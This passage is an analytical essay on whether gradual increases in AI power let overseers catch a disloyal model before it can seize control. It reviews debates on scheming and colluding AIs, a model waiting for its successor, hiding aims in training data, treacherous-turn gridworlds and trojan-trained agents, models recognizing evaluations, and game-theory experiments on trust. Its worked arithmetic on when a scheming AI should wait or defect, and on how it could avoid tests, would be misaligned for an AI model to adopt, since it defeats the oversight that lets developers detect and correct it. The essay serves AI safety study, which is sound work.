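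Barak expects the differences between neighboring models to be modest. In computer security, for example, he expects AI to match a top human expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, then a leading state, with noticeable gaps between these stages. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a run like that, which he takes to be a small addition to much longer training. He says a truly larger training run might make a model worse, but people would be able to see it.

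Barak also expects that if training leaves AIs with a tendency to pursue hidden aims, the harm they do will grow exponentially, much as their abilities have, and will become obvious long before it threatens everyone. The record of incidents can provide evidence for or against this prediction. He adds that researchers can often trace today's misconduct to its cause, so they can try to fix the cause as well as the symptom. For example, developers reward models for pleasing users and passing coding tests, and some models learn to flatter or cheat.

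Sable is also alone, whereas Barak expects there to be many AIs, which people will use to defend themselves and to study the next models. MacAskill describes a process in which people align an AI slightly below human level, then work with it to align the next one, and so on upward. How much this helps depends on how the risk of error at each step changes with the size of the step.

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI has ten levels to climb, and each one-level step carries a 1% chance that the current overseers, human and AI, fail to align the next model. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.6%. Cutting each step to a tenth of a level would increase the number of steps to a hundred.

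| How the risk of one step depends on its size | Risk of one small step | Combined risk of 100 small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square of the size | 0.01% | about 1% |
| Falls in proportion to the size | 0.1% | about 9.5% |
| Doesn't depend on the size | 1% | about 63% |

Barak's and MacAskill's optimism fits the first row, where a slightly stronger model is much easier to handle than a far stronger one. The last row would apply if each new training run risked producing a disloyal model, however small the improvement. In that case the company should release improvements gradually but retrain from scratch as rarely as possible. The chain also depends on the AI helpers being loyal. A disloyal helper could approve its successor as safe, and every later step would then rely on that judgment.

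Barak doesn't think alignment will succeed by default, and he expects today's methods to need replacing. People might explain away each failure as it comes. He thinks that if things end badly, it will be because humanity "had many shots and missed them all". He also admits that superintelligence might need a completely different approach from today's AI, so lessons from current models might not apply. If so, he expects superintelligence to arrive later and worries less about current development. A commenter objected that researchers might scale up current methods and find a new approach at the same time. This objection seems right, since a company with enormous computing power could use a new idea quickly.

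### Waiting on behalf of a successor

Barak's forecast of early, visible misbehavior fails if weak AIs hold back so that stronger ones can win. For that to happen, he says, a model would have to develop hidden aims, care only about taking over the world, and identify with a later model closely enough to wait for it. An AI that already controlled a decent-sized company would have to give up using it for its own ends and keep hiding its aims so that a later model could win.

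In the discussion of Barak's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether Barak would change his mind if all scheming AIs were perfectly allied with each other. A scheming AI is one that hides its aims so that it can achieve them later. If a model $M_n$ didn't mind whether it or a later model $M_{n+k}$ took over, it could wait. Barak left the question open, but he agreed that scheming and collusion were among the hardest things to study and said that researchers could still learn about them from current and upcoming models.

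The alliance doesn't have to be perfect. Let $s$ be the value a model puts on its successor's victory, as a fraction of the value it puts on its own. Its own chance of success is $p$ and its successor's is $q$, and a failed attempt now would alert people and ruin the successor's chance. If the model gets nothing from failing or from cooperating, it waits when

$$s \times q > p.$$

If a model has a 10% chance of winning and its successor has a 90% chance, the model waits if it values the successor's victory at more than about 11% of its own. A weak model can therefore have reason to wait even if it places little value on a later model's victory, because it has little to gain by acting itself.

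Barak's example of the company adds a smaller prize that the model can take now, which this inequality leaves out. Say the model values its own victory at 100 and its successor's at half that. Waiting is then worth $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 100 = 45$. If using the company for its own ends is worth 60 to the model, it does so and people may notice, but if that is worth only 5, it waits. So the argument from early misbehavior works well for AIs with modest aims but badly for AIs that want as much as possible.

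A successor might not share its predecessor's aims, but another commenter suggested that a model could pass its aims on. When developers use a model to write training data for the next one, it might work those aims into text that looks harmless. Developers could make this harder by keeping each model away from its successor's training, though they would lose a lot of cheap labor. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt and Shlegeris work, suggests that this "lying low" by early schemers may be the scariest kind of collusion between them. It would leave researchers with few failures to learn from and make it harder to build political will.

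Barak can reply that hiding has to work every time. If a model gave itself away in one conversation in 10,000, it would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 100,000 conversations without a slip. That is a serious problem for an AI that has to keep lying, but less of one for an AI that does good work and rarely thinks about anything else. The patient bookkeeper didn't falsify any accounts during those three clean years. A slip also helps only if someone notices it and doesn't mistake it for an ordinary error.

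### Hiding early and winning late

Greenblatt himself worries that AIs will be able to hide their scheming before they can easily take over. Above a capability level he calls X, all scheming AIs are smart enough to lie in wait undetected. AIs acting together can easily take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

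Suppose X is level 6, Y is level 10, and developers move up a tenth of a level at a time. They take forty steps between the two, and a group of allied schemers behaves well at every one. The developers then have a long clean record, but loyal AIs would have produced the same record, and the first informative test comes at level 10. Smaller steps would lengthen the record without making that test come any earlier.

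The schemers that researchers catch and study may also differ in kind from those that go undetected. *Continuity Assumptions* proposes learning from systems part of the way up, such as AIs that are superhuman in one field but still bad at planning to kill everyone, or that reason broadly but only within tight limits. Greenblatt's example allows for such systems, but it gives reason to doubt that a method that works on clumsy deceivers will work on skilled ones. Researchers could study schemers just below X, which are most like the dangerous ones, but they would miss many of them. If a method seemed to stop such an AI from scheming, researchers couldn't be sure that it hadn't just made the AI slightly better at hiding.

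Greenblatt suggests that researchers could still get some evidence by deliberately creating schemers whose goals conflict with those of later models. Such an AI has less reason to wait, so it is more likely to take a risk or accept a deal to reveal itself. If researchers could produce these schemers at every level, they could partly restore the survivable range. They would still have to show that a schemer made in a laboratory resembles one that arises by accident.

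Greenblatt calls the example relatively pessimistic, though not totally implausible. He broadly agrees with Barak that people will probably get to study scheming in advance, but thinks this could easily go badly. The abilities in his example could also arrive in a different order. If AIs could seize power before they could hide well, overseers would see clumsy plotting by AIs that were already dangerous, which would be frightening but informative. Shlegeris sees no particular reason why the two abilities should arrive together, or why a method that prevents scheming should stop working just when takeover becomes possible. That is a reason to doubt that the method would suddenly fail at Y, but it doesn't help if the method had already failed at X and nobody could tell.

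Small steps are harder to learn from when they come quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, told Barak that he also expects fairly continuous progress, but too fast for some useful incidents to happen in time. In such an incident, an AI would scheme against its company, take over a data center or win the trust of the company's leaders, and do more mischief before being shut down. If several such cases came before the first AI that could win, he said, people would have several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that power. Barak thought the scenario's timelines were too aggressive and expected many companies to release models often, with smaller differences between successive models. He agreed, though, that it would be risky for one company with no competitors to use its models only internally.

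### Training away what people can see

Even if AIs misbehave early, developers can learn the wrong lesson. Barak and his co-authors have found some tendency to pursue hidden aims in existing models, which he takes as evidence that researchers can observe and track the problem. A commenter who had worked on the same paper disagreed about what would happen next. They expected observed misbehavior to fall toward zero as models get better at recognizing tests and receive more safety training, and they expected this drop to look like progress. Companies also have commercial reasons to train against the misconduct users can see, without fixing the cause.

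The difficulty comes from a simple product:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{share detected}.$$

Suppose a model secretly works against its instructions in 10% of tasks and tests catch half of these cases, so the observed rate is 5%. After more training, the observed rate falls to 0.5%. The true rate may have fallen to 1%, with tests still catching half the cases, which would be a success. Or it may still be 10%, with tests now catching only one case in twenty. Developers can't tell which happened from the observed rate alone.

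Barak asked pessimists whether anything about current AIs could change their expectations. One commenter wanted either near-zero failure rates on safety tasks that models are already able to do, or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. Another warned that researchers trying to drive a failure rate to zero will count any fall in it as progress. Full understanding is a more robust standard because a model can't meet it by behaving well. But a small model that researchers fully understand may have no hidden aims to find.

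Yudkowsky describes how honest researchers could mistake a useless fix for one that works. They try one fix after another on AIs whose plots they can see, until one also seems to work on a somewhat smarter AI. That fix may be a real solution, or it may have passed by luck after many attempts. If a useless fix has a 5% chance of passing, researchers who try twenty have a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Scientists in other fields deal with this problem by setting some data aside and using it only once. AI developers could do the same with tests, but they would eventually run out of new ones, and no test they set aside can include a real opportunity for an AI's plot to succeed.

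Barak's point about causes affects how far a developer can trust a fall in observed cheating. If a developer stops rewarding a model for cheating on coding tests, it removes a reason to cheat. If it keeps the reward and punishes only the cheating it catches, it gives the model a reason to cheat more carefully. The observed rate would fall in both cases, but only the first developer would have much reason to believe that the model cheats less. Kokotajlo raised the further problem that tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others. A series of models could improve on every test while the kinds that nobody can test for get worse.

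### One critical moment or many

Barak objects to treating takeover as a single event and questions what would count as one. Taking over the United States surely would. Taking over North Korea might too, since other countries are not eager to risk a nuclear war to reverse it. Taking over a company and slowly increasing its power might also count. The abilities involved, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, are likely to arrive at different times. An AI might hack into a power grid it doesn't control, but Barak expects AIs to face a lot of friction in turning intelligence into control.

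This makes it hard to say when the second period begins, but a blurred boundary isn't necessarily safer to cross. One commenter asked what could change gradually between "people don't have to get alignment right to survive" and "people get only one try", and suggested it was the chance that a given failure is fatal. On that view, each new model is a gamble with slightly worse odds than the last. The commenter ruled out a gradual change in the number of tries because it is hard to imagine an AI that kills everyone only after people fail to align it three times in a row.

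Many untested moments can also be worse than one. Another commenter pictured a company that aligns one superintelligent AI, then a smarter one the next year, then a third. Each success gives the company more time to improve its methods, but those successes don't protect it if it later fails. If each of ten models carries a 5% chance of disaster, the combined risk is about 40%. Barak would reply that the odds should improve with each success, and that loyal AIs from earlier rounds would help contain a disloyal one. Both would reduce the combined risk, but taking small steps doesn't by itself ensure either.

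A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argued that AI safety should work like car safety, which engineers steadily improve without ever solving, and that alignment only needs to be good enough. Someone replied with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart because seals in a booster had become too cold to hold back hot gas. Engineers can improve a seal gradually, but on any given launch it either holds or fails. How much alignment is good enough may also depend on how powerful the AI is. In the discussion of Barak's essay, one commenter described a weak AI whose goals differ slightly from humanity's and which does vaguely useful things. A much stronger AI whose goals differ by exactly the same amount might get rid of humanity to satisfy them better, even though alignment had carried over perfectly from the weaker AI.

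Several AIs would make a single point of failure less likely if their faults were independent. Defenders of the book reply that all the AIs might scheme and take over together. Critics think this is less likely than one AI scheming alone. That must be true, but how much less likely depends on how similar the AIs are, and models trained by similar methods could share a fault. The critics also make a fair point that if near-certain disaster depends on five assumptions, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 59%. That weakens the case that disaster is inevitable, but 59% is still high.

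### Steps too small to notice

The danger discussed so far is an AI that defects once it can win. Small steps carry a different risk, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People could lose control of their future bit by bit, without any AI plotting against them or even disobeying.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even harsh rulers have some reason to keep the population productive and cooperative. If AI does more of this work, people lose bargaining power as well as jobs. The losses can reinforce each other, because a company that earns more by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying for rules that favor replacement. People might still vote and complain, but companies and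 governments would have less reason to respond.

Gradual trust can move most important decisions from people to AI without any warning. At every step the overseers ask whether the AI behaved well, find that it did, and hand over a little more. If 1% of the important decisions that people still make passed to AI each month, no single month would alarm anyone, but after ten years people would be making only about 30% of them. The survivable range is irrelevant here, because the AI never makes an attempt that the overseers could catch.

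Larger steps might attract attention, but they would bring back the danger of skipping the range. Overseers would do better to compare the present with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous step. A hospital, for example, could ask each year whether its staff could still run it for a month without AI, and not only whether this year's system is slightly better than last year's. Competition would discourage the hospital from keeping that ability, since spare staff cost money.

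Barak describes a different path to a similar situation. He expects many AI models to gradually become deeply embedded in infrastructure. He accepts that if all of them suddenly turned malicious at that point, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, quite possibly including human extinction. He hopes that by then researchers will have strong ways to measure, monitor and predict the risks. In his account, people reach that point through a long series of individually reasonable decisions, so it matters whether anyone tracks their combined effect.

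### What each side accepts

Neither side thinks small steps are enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's loyalty remains untested until it can win, however gradually it gains power. Barak thinks failures will probably be visible much earlier, but he accepts that people may not act on them. Greenblatt expects people to have some opportunity to study the problem, but sees many ways they could waste it. Kulveit and colleagues add that people could respond correctly to every betrayal and still end up powerless.

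The claim that small steps are necessary gets more support than the claim that they are sufficient, though for different reasons. Barak's hopes depend on modest differences between models, since a very large jump would remove the intermediate failures he wants to learn from. But his belief that imperfect schemers give themselves away weakens the case for necessity, as does Goertzel's objection. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that skipping levels makes things worse, but they don't think gradual trust can reveal loyalty at any step size. In their view, small steps are necessary, but people also need a far better understanding of how AIs think.

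## Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents

Yudkowsky and Barak disagree about what disloyal AIs would do, and argument alone is unlikely to settle the question. Economists have tested a human version of the problem by raising the stakes between strangers at different speeds and observing who cooperates. Some experiments test whether willing partners can overcome their doubts about each other. Others test whether one person can tell an honest partner from a dishonest one, and only these closely resemble the problem of trusting an AI.

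### Groups with no traitor

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, put 256 people, most of them students in Beijing, into groups of four whose members couldn't talk to each other. In each period, every player received 20 points and could either put a fixed stake into a common pool or keep everything. If all four contributed, each got back twice their stake. If anyone didn't, the contributors lost their stakes. At the highest stake of 14 points, a player finished the period with 34 points if all four contributed, 20 if they kept everything, and 6 if they contributed but someone else didn't.

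Three sets of 18 groups faced the same high stakes in periods 7 to 12 but reached them differently. (Ten more groups served to check that players' accumulated earnings didn't explain the results.)

| Schedule | Stakes in periods 1 to 6 | Groups succeeding in period 7 | Groups succeeding in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 throughout | 17% | 17% |
| One large jump | 2 throughout | 33% | 33% |
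| Small steps | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 67% | 61% |

Raising the stakes in small steps clearly worked better than starting with high stakes. The advantage of small steps over the single jump is less certain because, with only 18 groups on each schedule, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two over the last six periods about 6% of the time.

When the stakes rose from 2 to 14 in a single jump, the share of players who contributed fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by nearly 40, because a group fails if even one member is too nervous to contribute. If each of four members independently contributes 90% of the time, all four contribute 66% of the time, but that drops to 32% if each contributes 75% of the time.

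Nobody in this game gained by holding out when the others contributed, so the only selfish reason to hold out was fear that someone else would. Players also didn't know what the later stakes would be, so they had no reason to build up trust in order to abuse it. Small steps therefore reassured partners who already had good reason to cooperate, which is almost no evidence that small steps would expose a partner who had reason not to.

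After period 12 of the experiment, Ye and colleagues shuffled all the players into new groups at high stakes. Of the players whose stakes had risen in small steps, 86% contributed in the first period with their new partners, compared with 74% of everyone else. The new partners hadn't earned this extra confidence, and it vanished after one disappointing period. Overseers who have had good results with one AI model might place the same unearned confidence in its successor.

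### When the second round is worth more

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin each play 20 two-round games, always with a new partner. In each round, a player could either take $x$ points or give the partner $3x$. Two players who both give do better than two who both take, but each does better by taking, whatever the other does. The values of $x$ in the two rounds always added up to 10, and Andreoni and Samuelson changed the size of the step from the first round to the second by varying how much of that total came in the second.

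| Second-round stakes compared with first | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two | First-round cooperators who then defected | Average joint earnings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42% | 14% | at least 67% | 31.2 |
| 1.5 times | 55% | 16% | at least 71% | 32.7 |
| 2.3 times | 67% | 13% | at least 81% | 31.6 |
| 4 times | 76% | 14% | at least 82% | 30.6 |
| 9 times | 78% | 8% | at least 90% | 26.0 |

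The fourth column is calculated from the second and third. When stakes rose ninefold, 78% of players cooperated in round one and 8% in round two. At most 8 of every 78 first-round cooperators could have cooperated again, so at least 70 stopped cooperating in round two.

When a single round carried all the money, only 10% to 13% of players cooperated, which is roughly the share who would cooperate with nothing to gain from it later. In games where the second round was worth less than half as much as the first, 16% or 17% cooperated in the first round, so most of the players who were willing to take the money took it at once. First-round behavior was a fairly good guide to character when little money was still to come, but it was very poor when later rounds carried a lot. Watson's models predict the same thing, since stakes that rise too fast give a bad partner a reason to wait.

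The ninefold case calls for caution. The total was fixed, so a larger step always came with a smaller first round, and the figures can't separate the effect of the jump from that of a trivial first test. Players were also more generous when less money was at stake. And everyone knew the second round was the last, so they had no selfish reason to behave well in it.

Joint earnings peaked when the second round was worth between one and a half and two times the first. In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2019), players later divided the stakes between the rounds themselves, in a study based on the same idea that the second round should be larger, but not by too much. However, the schedule that maximizes joint earnings doesn't reveal the most about the players. When the second round was worth 1.5 times the first, more than two thirds of the players who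 looked cooperative in round one still defected in round two.

*Incremental approaches to establishing trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson, 2008) compared small, rising investments in a partner with a single investment, a series that could only shrink, and a series that could go either way. The results were mixed. Repeated investment generally produced more cooperation than a single investment, and people who had the choice seemed to prefer to build trust gradually. This preference is not evidence that building trust gradually reveals who is untrustworthy.

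### Partners who may be dishonest

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) reports an experiment much closer to the AI case, in which only one side could betray the other. It involved 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A sender chose how far to trust a receiver, who then either repaid that trust or defaulted. One receiver in eight was a computer that always repaid, so every sender knew that some receivers were reliable but not which ones.

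These were the points at stake in the basic version:

| Trust | Sender, if repaid | Receiver, if repaying | Sender, after a default | Receiver, if defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 15 | no choice to make | no choice to make |
| Low | 32 | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Medium | 44 | 36 | 12 | 72 |
| High | 56 | 42 | 0 | 80 |

Each pairing had a 75% chance of continuing after every round, and receivers' points lost a third of their value each round. A point in the next round was therefore worth half a point now to a receiver.

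Suppose a selfish receiver expects the sender to raise trust by one level after each repayment and never to trust again after a default. The 15 points a round that the receiver gets without trust are then worth 15 in total, counted from the moment of the default. At low trust, defaulting is worth $42 + 15 = 57$. Repaying now and defaulting at medium trust in the next round is worth

$$22 + 0.5 \times (72 + 15) = 65.5,$$

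so the receiver repays. At medium trust, defaulting is worth $72 + 15 = 87$, while waiting for high trust is worth $36 + 0.5 \times (80 + 15) = 83.5$. The receiver defaults.

Medium trust is the closest this game comes to a survivable range. If the receiver defaults there, the sender is left with 12 points instead of the 24 available without trusting anyone. If the sender went straight from low trust to high, the same receiver would repay at low trust, default at high trust and leave the sender with nothing. Trying medium trust first therefore halves the sender's loss in finding out that the receiver will default.

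The students behaved roughly as this arithmetic suggests. In the basic version, 67% of senders began with low trust. In the first round of a pairing, human receivers repaid low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. If everyone who would repay high trust would also repay low trust, then only about 40% of those who repaid low trust would have repaid high trust. Seeing low trust repaid should therefore raise a sender's confidence that the receiver would repay high trust from 24% to about 40%, which is useful but far from proof of loyalty.

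Kartal and colleagues mainly wanted to know what is lost by building trust gradually, so they had other students play a version with only two choices, no trust and high trust. On a scale where 0 means that nobody ever trusts and 1 means full cooperation, pairs in the basic version scored 0.33 with the intermediate levels and 0.46 without them. The intermediate levels lowered the score because they produce smaller gains and most senders would have taken the larger risk anyway. They raised the score only in the riskiest of four versions, where trust paid less and three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted. In that version, pairs scored 0.13 with the intermediate levels and 0.01 without them, since most senders trusted nobody when high trust was the only alternative.

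These scores add both sides' points together, so a dishonest receiver's winnings count as a benefit. An overseer wouldn't count a disloyal AI's gains that way. For senders alone, the intermediate levels made no statistically clear difference in three of the versions and helped in the riskiest one. Even there, they raised senders' earnings only to about what senders would have earned by never trusting anyone.

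Receivers tended to repay high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the gradual game, even when senders offered the same level of trust. Kartal and colleagues suggest that constant small tests may signal distrust or teach people to think more strategically. It is unclear whether constant testing during training would affect an AI in a similar way.

In these experiments with people, a betrayal could not fail, so no player faced the choice that a disloyal AI would face in the survivable range.

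### Link and the shopkeeper

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a toy model of the treacherous turn with characters from the video game series *The Legend of Zelda*. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) explain how the model works in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

1. An agent called Link gets a reward for every heart it collects.
2. A shopkeeper wants Link to drop crystals into a hole, and pays in hearts from a machine.
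3. Link would get more hearts by running the machine itself, but blocks of ice protect both the machine and the shopkeeper, who can also switch Link off and penalize it.
4. Somewhere on the map is a bow that can break the ice and kill the shopkeeper. Many of the crystals lie behind ice too, so the shopkeeper has a reason to let Link keep the bow.

Link delivers crystals while it is weak. Once it has the bow, its best plan is to kill the shopkeeper and take the hearts. Link's goal and intelligence stay the same, but one new item makes betrayal the better plan, as the client account did for the law firm's old model. Armstrong pointed out that a simple rule would save the shopkeeper, such as switching Link off whenever it comes within range with the bow, but real situations are rarely so easy to police.

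*A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (Trazzi, 2018) implements a version of this model as a working program. Each episode lasts 200 moves. For the first 100, Link has an ordinary bow that kills the shopkeeper half the time. For the last 100, it has a "bow of light" that never misses. Link gains 1 point for each heart, loses 10 for shooting at the shopkeeper and missing, and loses 100 for touching the machine while the shopkeeper is alive. It loses a tenth of a point for most other actions. Link learned by trial and error, keeping a table of how well each action had worked in each situation. After 2,000 episodes, it delivered crystals for the first half of every episode and killed the shopkeeper in the second.

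Would smaller steps have exposed it? Probably not, with these rewards. The map resets after each heart, so if the shopkeeper comes back each time, every stolen heart requires another killing. An agent that keeps shooting until it hits, with a chance $p$ of hitting each time, misses $(1-p)/p$ times on average. Shooting can therefore pay only if

$$10 \times \frac{1-p}{p} < 1,$$

which means a $p$ above about 91%. The small penalties for other actions barely change this figure, and the true threshold is higher still, since Link can also earn hearts honestly. However slowly its aim improved, a Link that understood these rewards wouldn't shoot until it was almost certain to succeed. The heavy penalty for missing has emptied the survivable range. With a penalty of 1 the minimum threshold would be 50%, and with a penalty of a quarter of a point it would be 20%.

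A commenter on Trazzi's post wanted Link's power to grow naturally instead of in one jump. Trazzi expected this to make little difference to the agent, which would behave well up to some threshold of power and betray the shopkeeper beyond it, however many levels there were. That seems right about the agent, but the outcome for the shopkeeper depends on how far above the threshold Link is when it first attempts a betrayal.

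Another commenter argued that the program demonstrates Goertzel's "sordid stumble", because Link learned that betrayal pays by trying it repeatedly, and anyone watching its early episodes would have seen the betrayals. A third suggested treating the first 1,999 episodes as a kind of planning in Link's mind before the one that counts. The objection is more convincing than the reply for this program, but the reply would apply to an AI that could plan that way.

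### Training a neural network to betray

Trazzi's agent had memorized a single sequence of moves and, as Ashcraft and colleagues point out, failed completely if it started from a different square. They wanted to know whether the turn would also appear in deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network that can handle unfamiliar situations. They randomized the positions of Link, the crystals, the hole and the hearts, and adjusted the rewards so that an agent with the bow of light would always earn more by betrayal than by honest work.

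The networks didn't turn to betrayal. Even the honest task was hard for them to learn, and once they had learned it they stopped exploring, so they never reached the higher reward that betrayal would have earned.

Ashcraft and colleagues then directly trained an agent to betray. They borrowed a method from research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that a particular signal sets off. Four copies of the game contained no bow of light and rewarded only delivering crystals. Another four gave Link the bow from the start and rewarded only killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. The team tested the agent in episodes where it received the bow partway through. In 88 out of 100 episodes, it was harmless before it got the bow and hostile afterward. A second agent, trained only from positions where betrayal earned more reward, did so in 75, and a third, which learned by imitating a scripted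 traitor, did so in 89.

Ashcraft and colleagues got a similar result in Absent Supervisor, a simpler game from Google DeepMind. The agent has to reach a goal, and the shortest path crosses a square that a supervisor punishes it for touching. When the supervisor was present in a random half of the training episodes, the agent learned to take the long way when supervised and the shortcut when not, and it made no errors in testing. They don't count any of this as a true treacherous turn, because the agents had practiced both behaviors in training.

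The turn didn't appear by itself, but this is only weak evidence that it won't appear in more capable systems. These networks could learn only from rewards they had already received, so they couldn't foresee a benefit from something they had never tried. A language model that has read thousands of stories about betrayal might foresee one. All three agents with the trained-in turn had perfect records in 100 episodes without the bow, and nearly always attacked when they had it from the start. This supports the narrower point that no number of further episodes without the bow would have distinguished them from an honest agent.

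### An experiment that varies the jump

Neither Trazzi nor Ashcraft and colleagues varied the size of the jump in power. Trazzi's Link always goes from a 50% chance of killing the shopkeeper to certainty, and the later agents go from having no bow to having a perfect one. Changing this would be fairly easy. An experimenter could start Link's chance of success at 10%, raise it to 100% in steps of different sizes, and set the penalty for failure to produce different thresholds. If each agent tries as soon as its chance reaches its threshold, these are the chances that its first attempt fails:

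| Size of each step | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 60% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 percentage points | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| 90 percentage points | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment would be useful mainly for showing how real agents depart from this table. Andreoni and Samuelson's players held back in round one because they knew a larger prize was coming, so only some agents should know the schedule in advance. The agents would also need to plan from a description of the game, as a commenter on Trazzi's post suggested, since an agent that learns by repeated betrayal exposes itself in the process. Some agents should be loyal but clumsy, so that the experimenter learns how often overseers mistake an accident for betrayal as well as how often they catch traitors.

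### Pretended power

A language model, unlike a gridworld agent, might know that it is in a game. The forum post *Sketching out a minimum environment to demonstrate the Treacherous Turn* proposes a simulated world where AIs compete for limited resources. Its first requirement is that the AI can't tell the world is artificial, since otherwise it may put off its betrayal until it is out of the simulation. A commenter saw a dilemma, because an AI clever enough to plan a takeover would probably have to learn from a vast amount of human writing, and would then know what the real world looks like. The post's author had noticed a related problem: training an AI in one new world after another teaches it that its worlds don't last.

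If developers could stage the convincing fake opportunity that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, they would have much less need to increase an AI's power in small steps.

Even mild suspicion spoils such a test. Suppose an AI sees an opportunity that would succeed 90% of the time if it were real, but thinks there is an even chance that it is a test. It would put its chance of success at $0.5 \times 0.9 = 45\%$, so an AI with a threshold of 50% would leave the opportunity alone. The same suspicion would also hold it back from a real opportunity, so frequent tests can deter a disloyal AI even when they fail to expose it, but only while it can't tell tests from real opportunities.

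In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human comparison. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. This is unfortunate because agents are the systems with the most access.

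An AI can be selective without recognizing every test, as long as it finds some opportunities that it is nearly sure are real. The table below shows what share of real opportunities an AI could safely take while falling for only a small share of tests. These figures hold if the AI's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for tests and for real situations.

| AUC | Real opportunities taken, if it falls for 1% of tests | Real opportunities taken, if it falls for 0.1% of tests |
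|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

Running many tests helps a good deal at lower AUCs. An AI that falls for 1% of tests has a 63% chance of giving itself away at least once in 100 independent tests. To cut that chance to about 10%, it has to fall for only 0.1% of tests, and it would then pass up 96% of its real opportunities at an AUC of 0.83, but only 42% at 0.99. But tests that share a style or a common flaw are not independent, and an AI that spots the flaw will pass all of them, as Ofria's digital organisms did until he randomized the inputs.

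*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models change their behavior when they recognize a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of principles against deception before acting, and the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. The researchers raised and lowered this awareness and found that the more aware the models were, the less often they acted covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognizing tests more often, and the 0.4% could understate how often the same model would act covertly when it believed nobody was checking.

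Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. A model that recognizes that an opportunity to seize power is staged might take it because it thinks the researchers want a story about a rogue AI. Both good behavior and misconduct in an implausible test are therefore weaker evidence about a model's loyalty than they seem.

Giving an AI a small amount of real power avoids much of this difficulty, because the AI then has something real to take. But like the patient bookkeeper, it may be waiting until it has more power before it takes anything.

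## How large the jumps between model generations have been

A developer that wants to give a new model only slightly more power than the last has to know how much more capable the new model is. It mostly learns this by testing the model after training, so a step may turn out larger than anyone intended. Several measures of AI progress follow fairly smooth curves, but this is reassuring only if equal movements along a curve bring roughly equal gains in what an AI could get away with.

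### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published one of the company's internal measures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI begins by pretraining a model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

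$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's computer code. The third column below converts them into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
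|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| First model to solve open mathematics problems in quantity | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model with a typical next-token probability of about 0.76, solutions to questions that Pachocki and his colleagues had long thought about began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. He also reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity at a probability below 0.8. These gains appeared between models whose typical probabilities differ by about ten percentage points.

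Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That range is about as far below the mathematics model as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5. He doesn't know what the abilities will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. No one could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier values either. So a developer could know exactly how far the next model will move along the curve without knowing what it will be able to do.

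### Doubts about the curve

The curve has fallen unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, were much lower by GPT-6.2, and are lower still for OpenAI's next internal model. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

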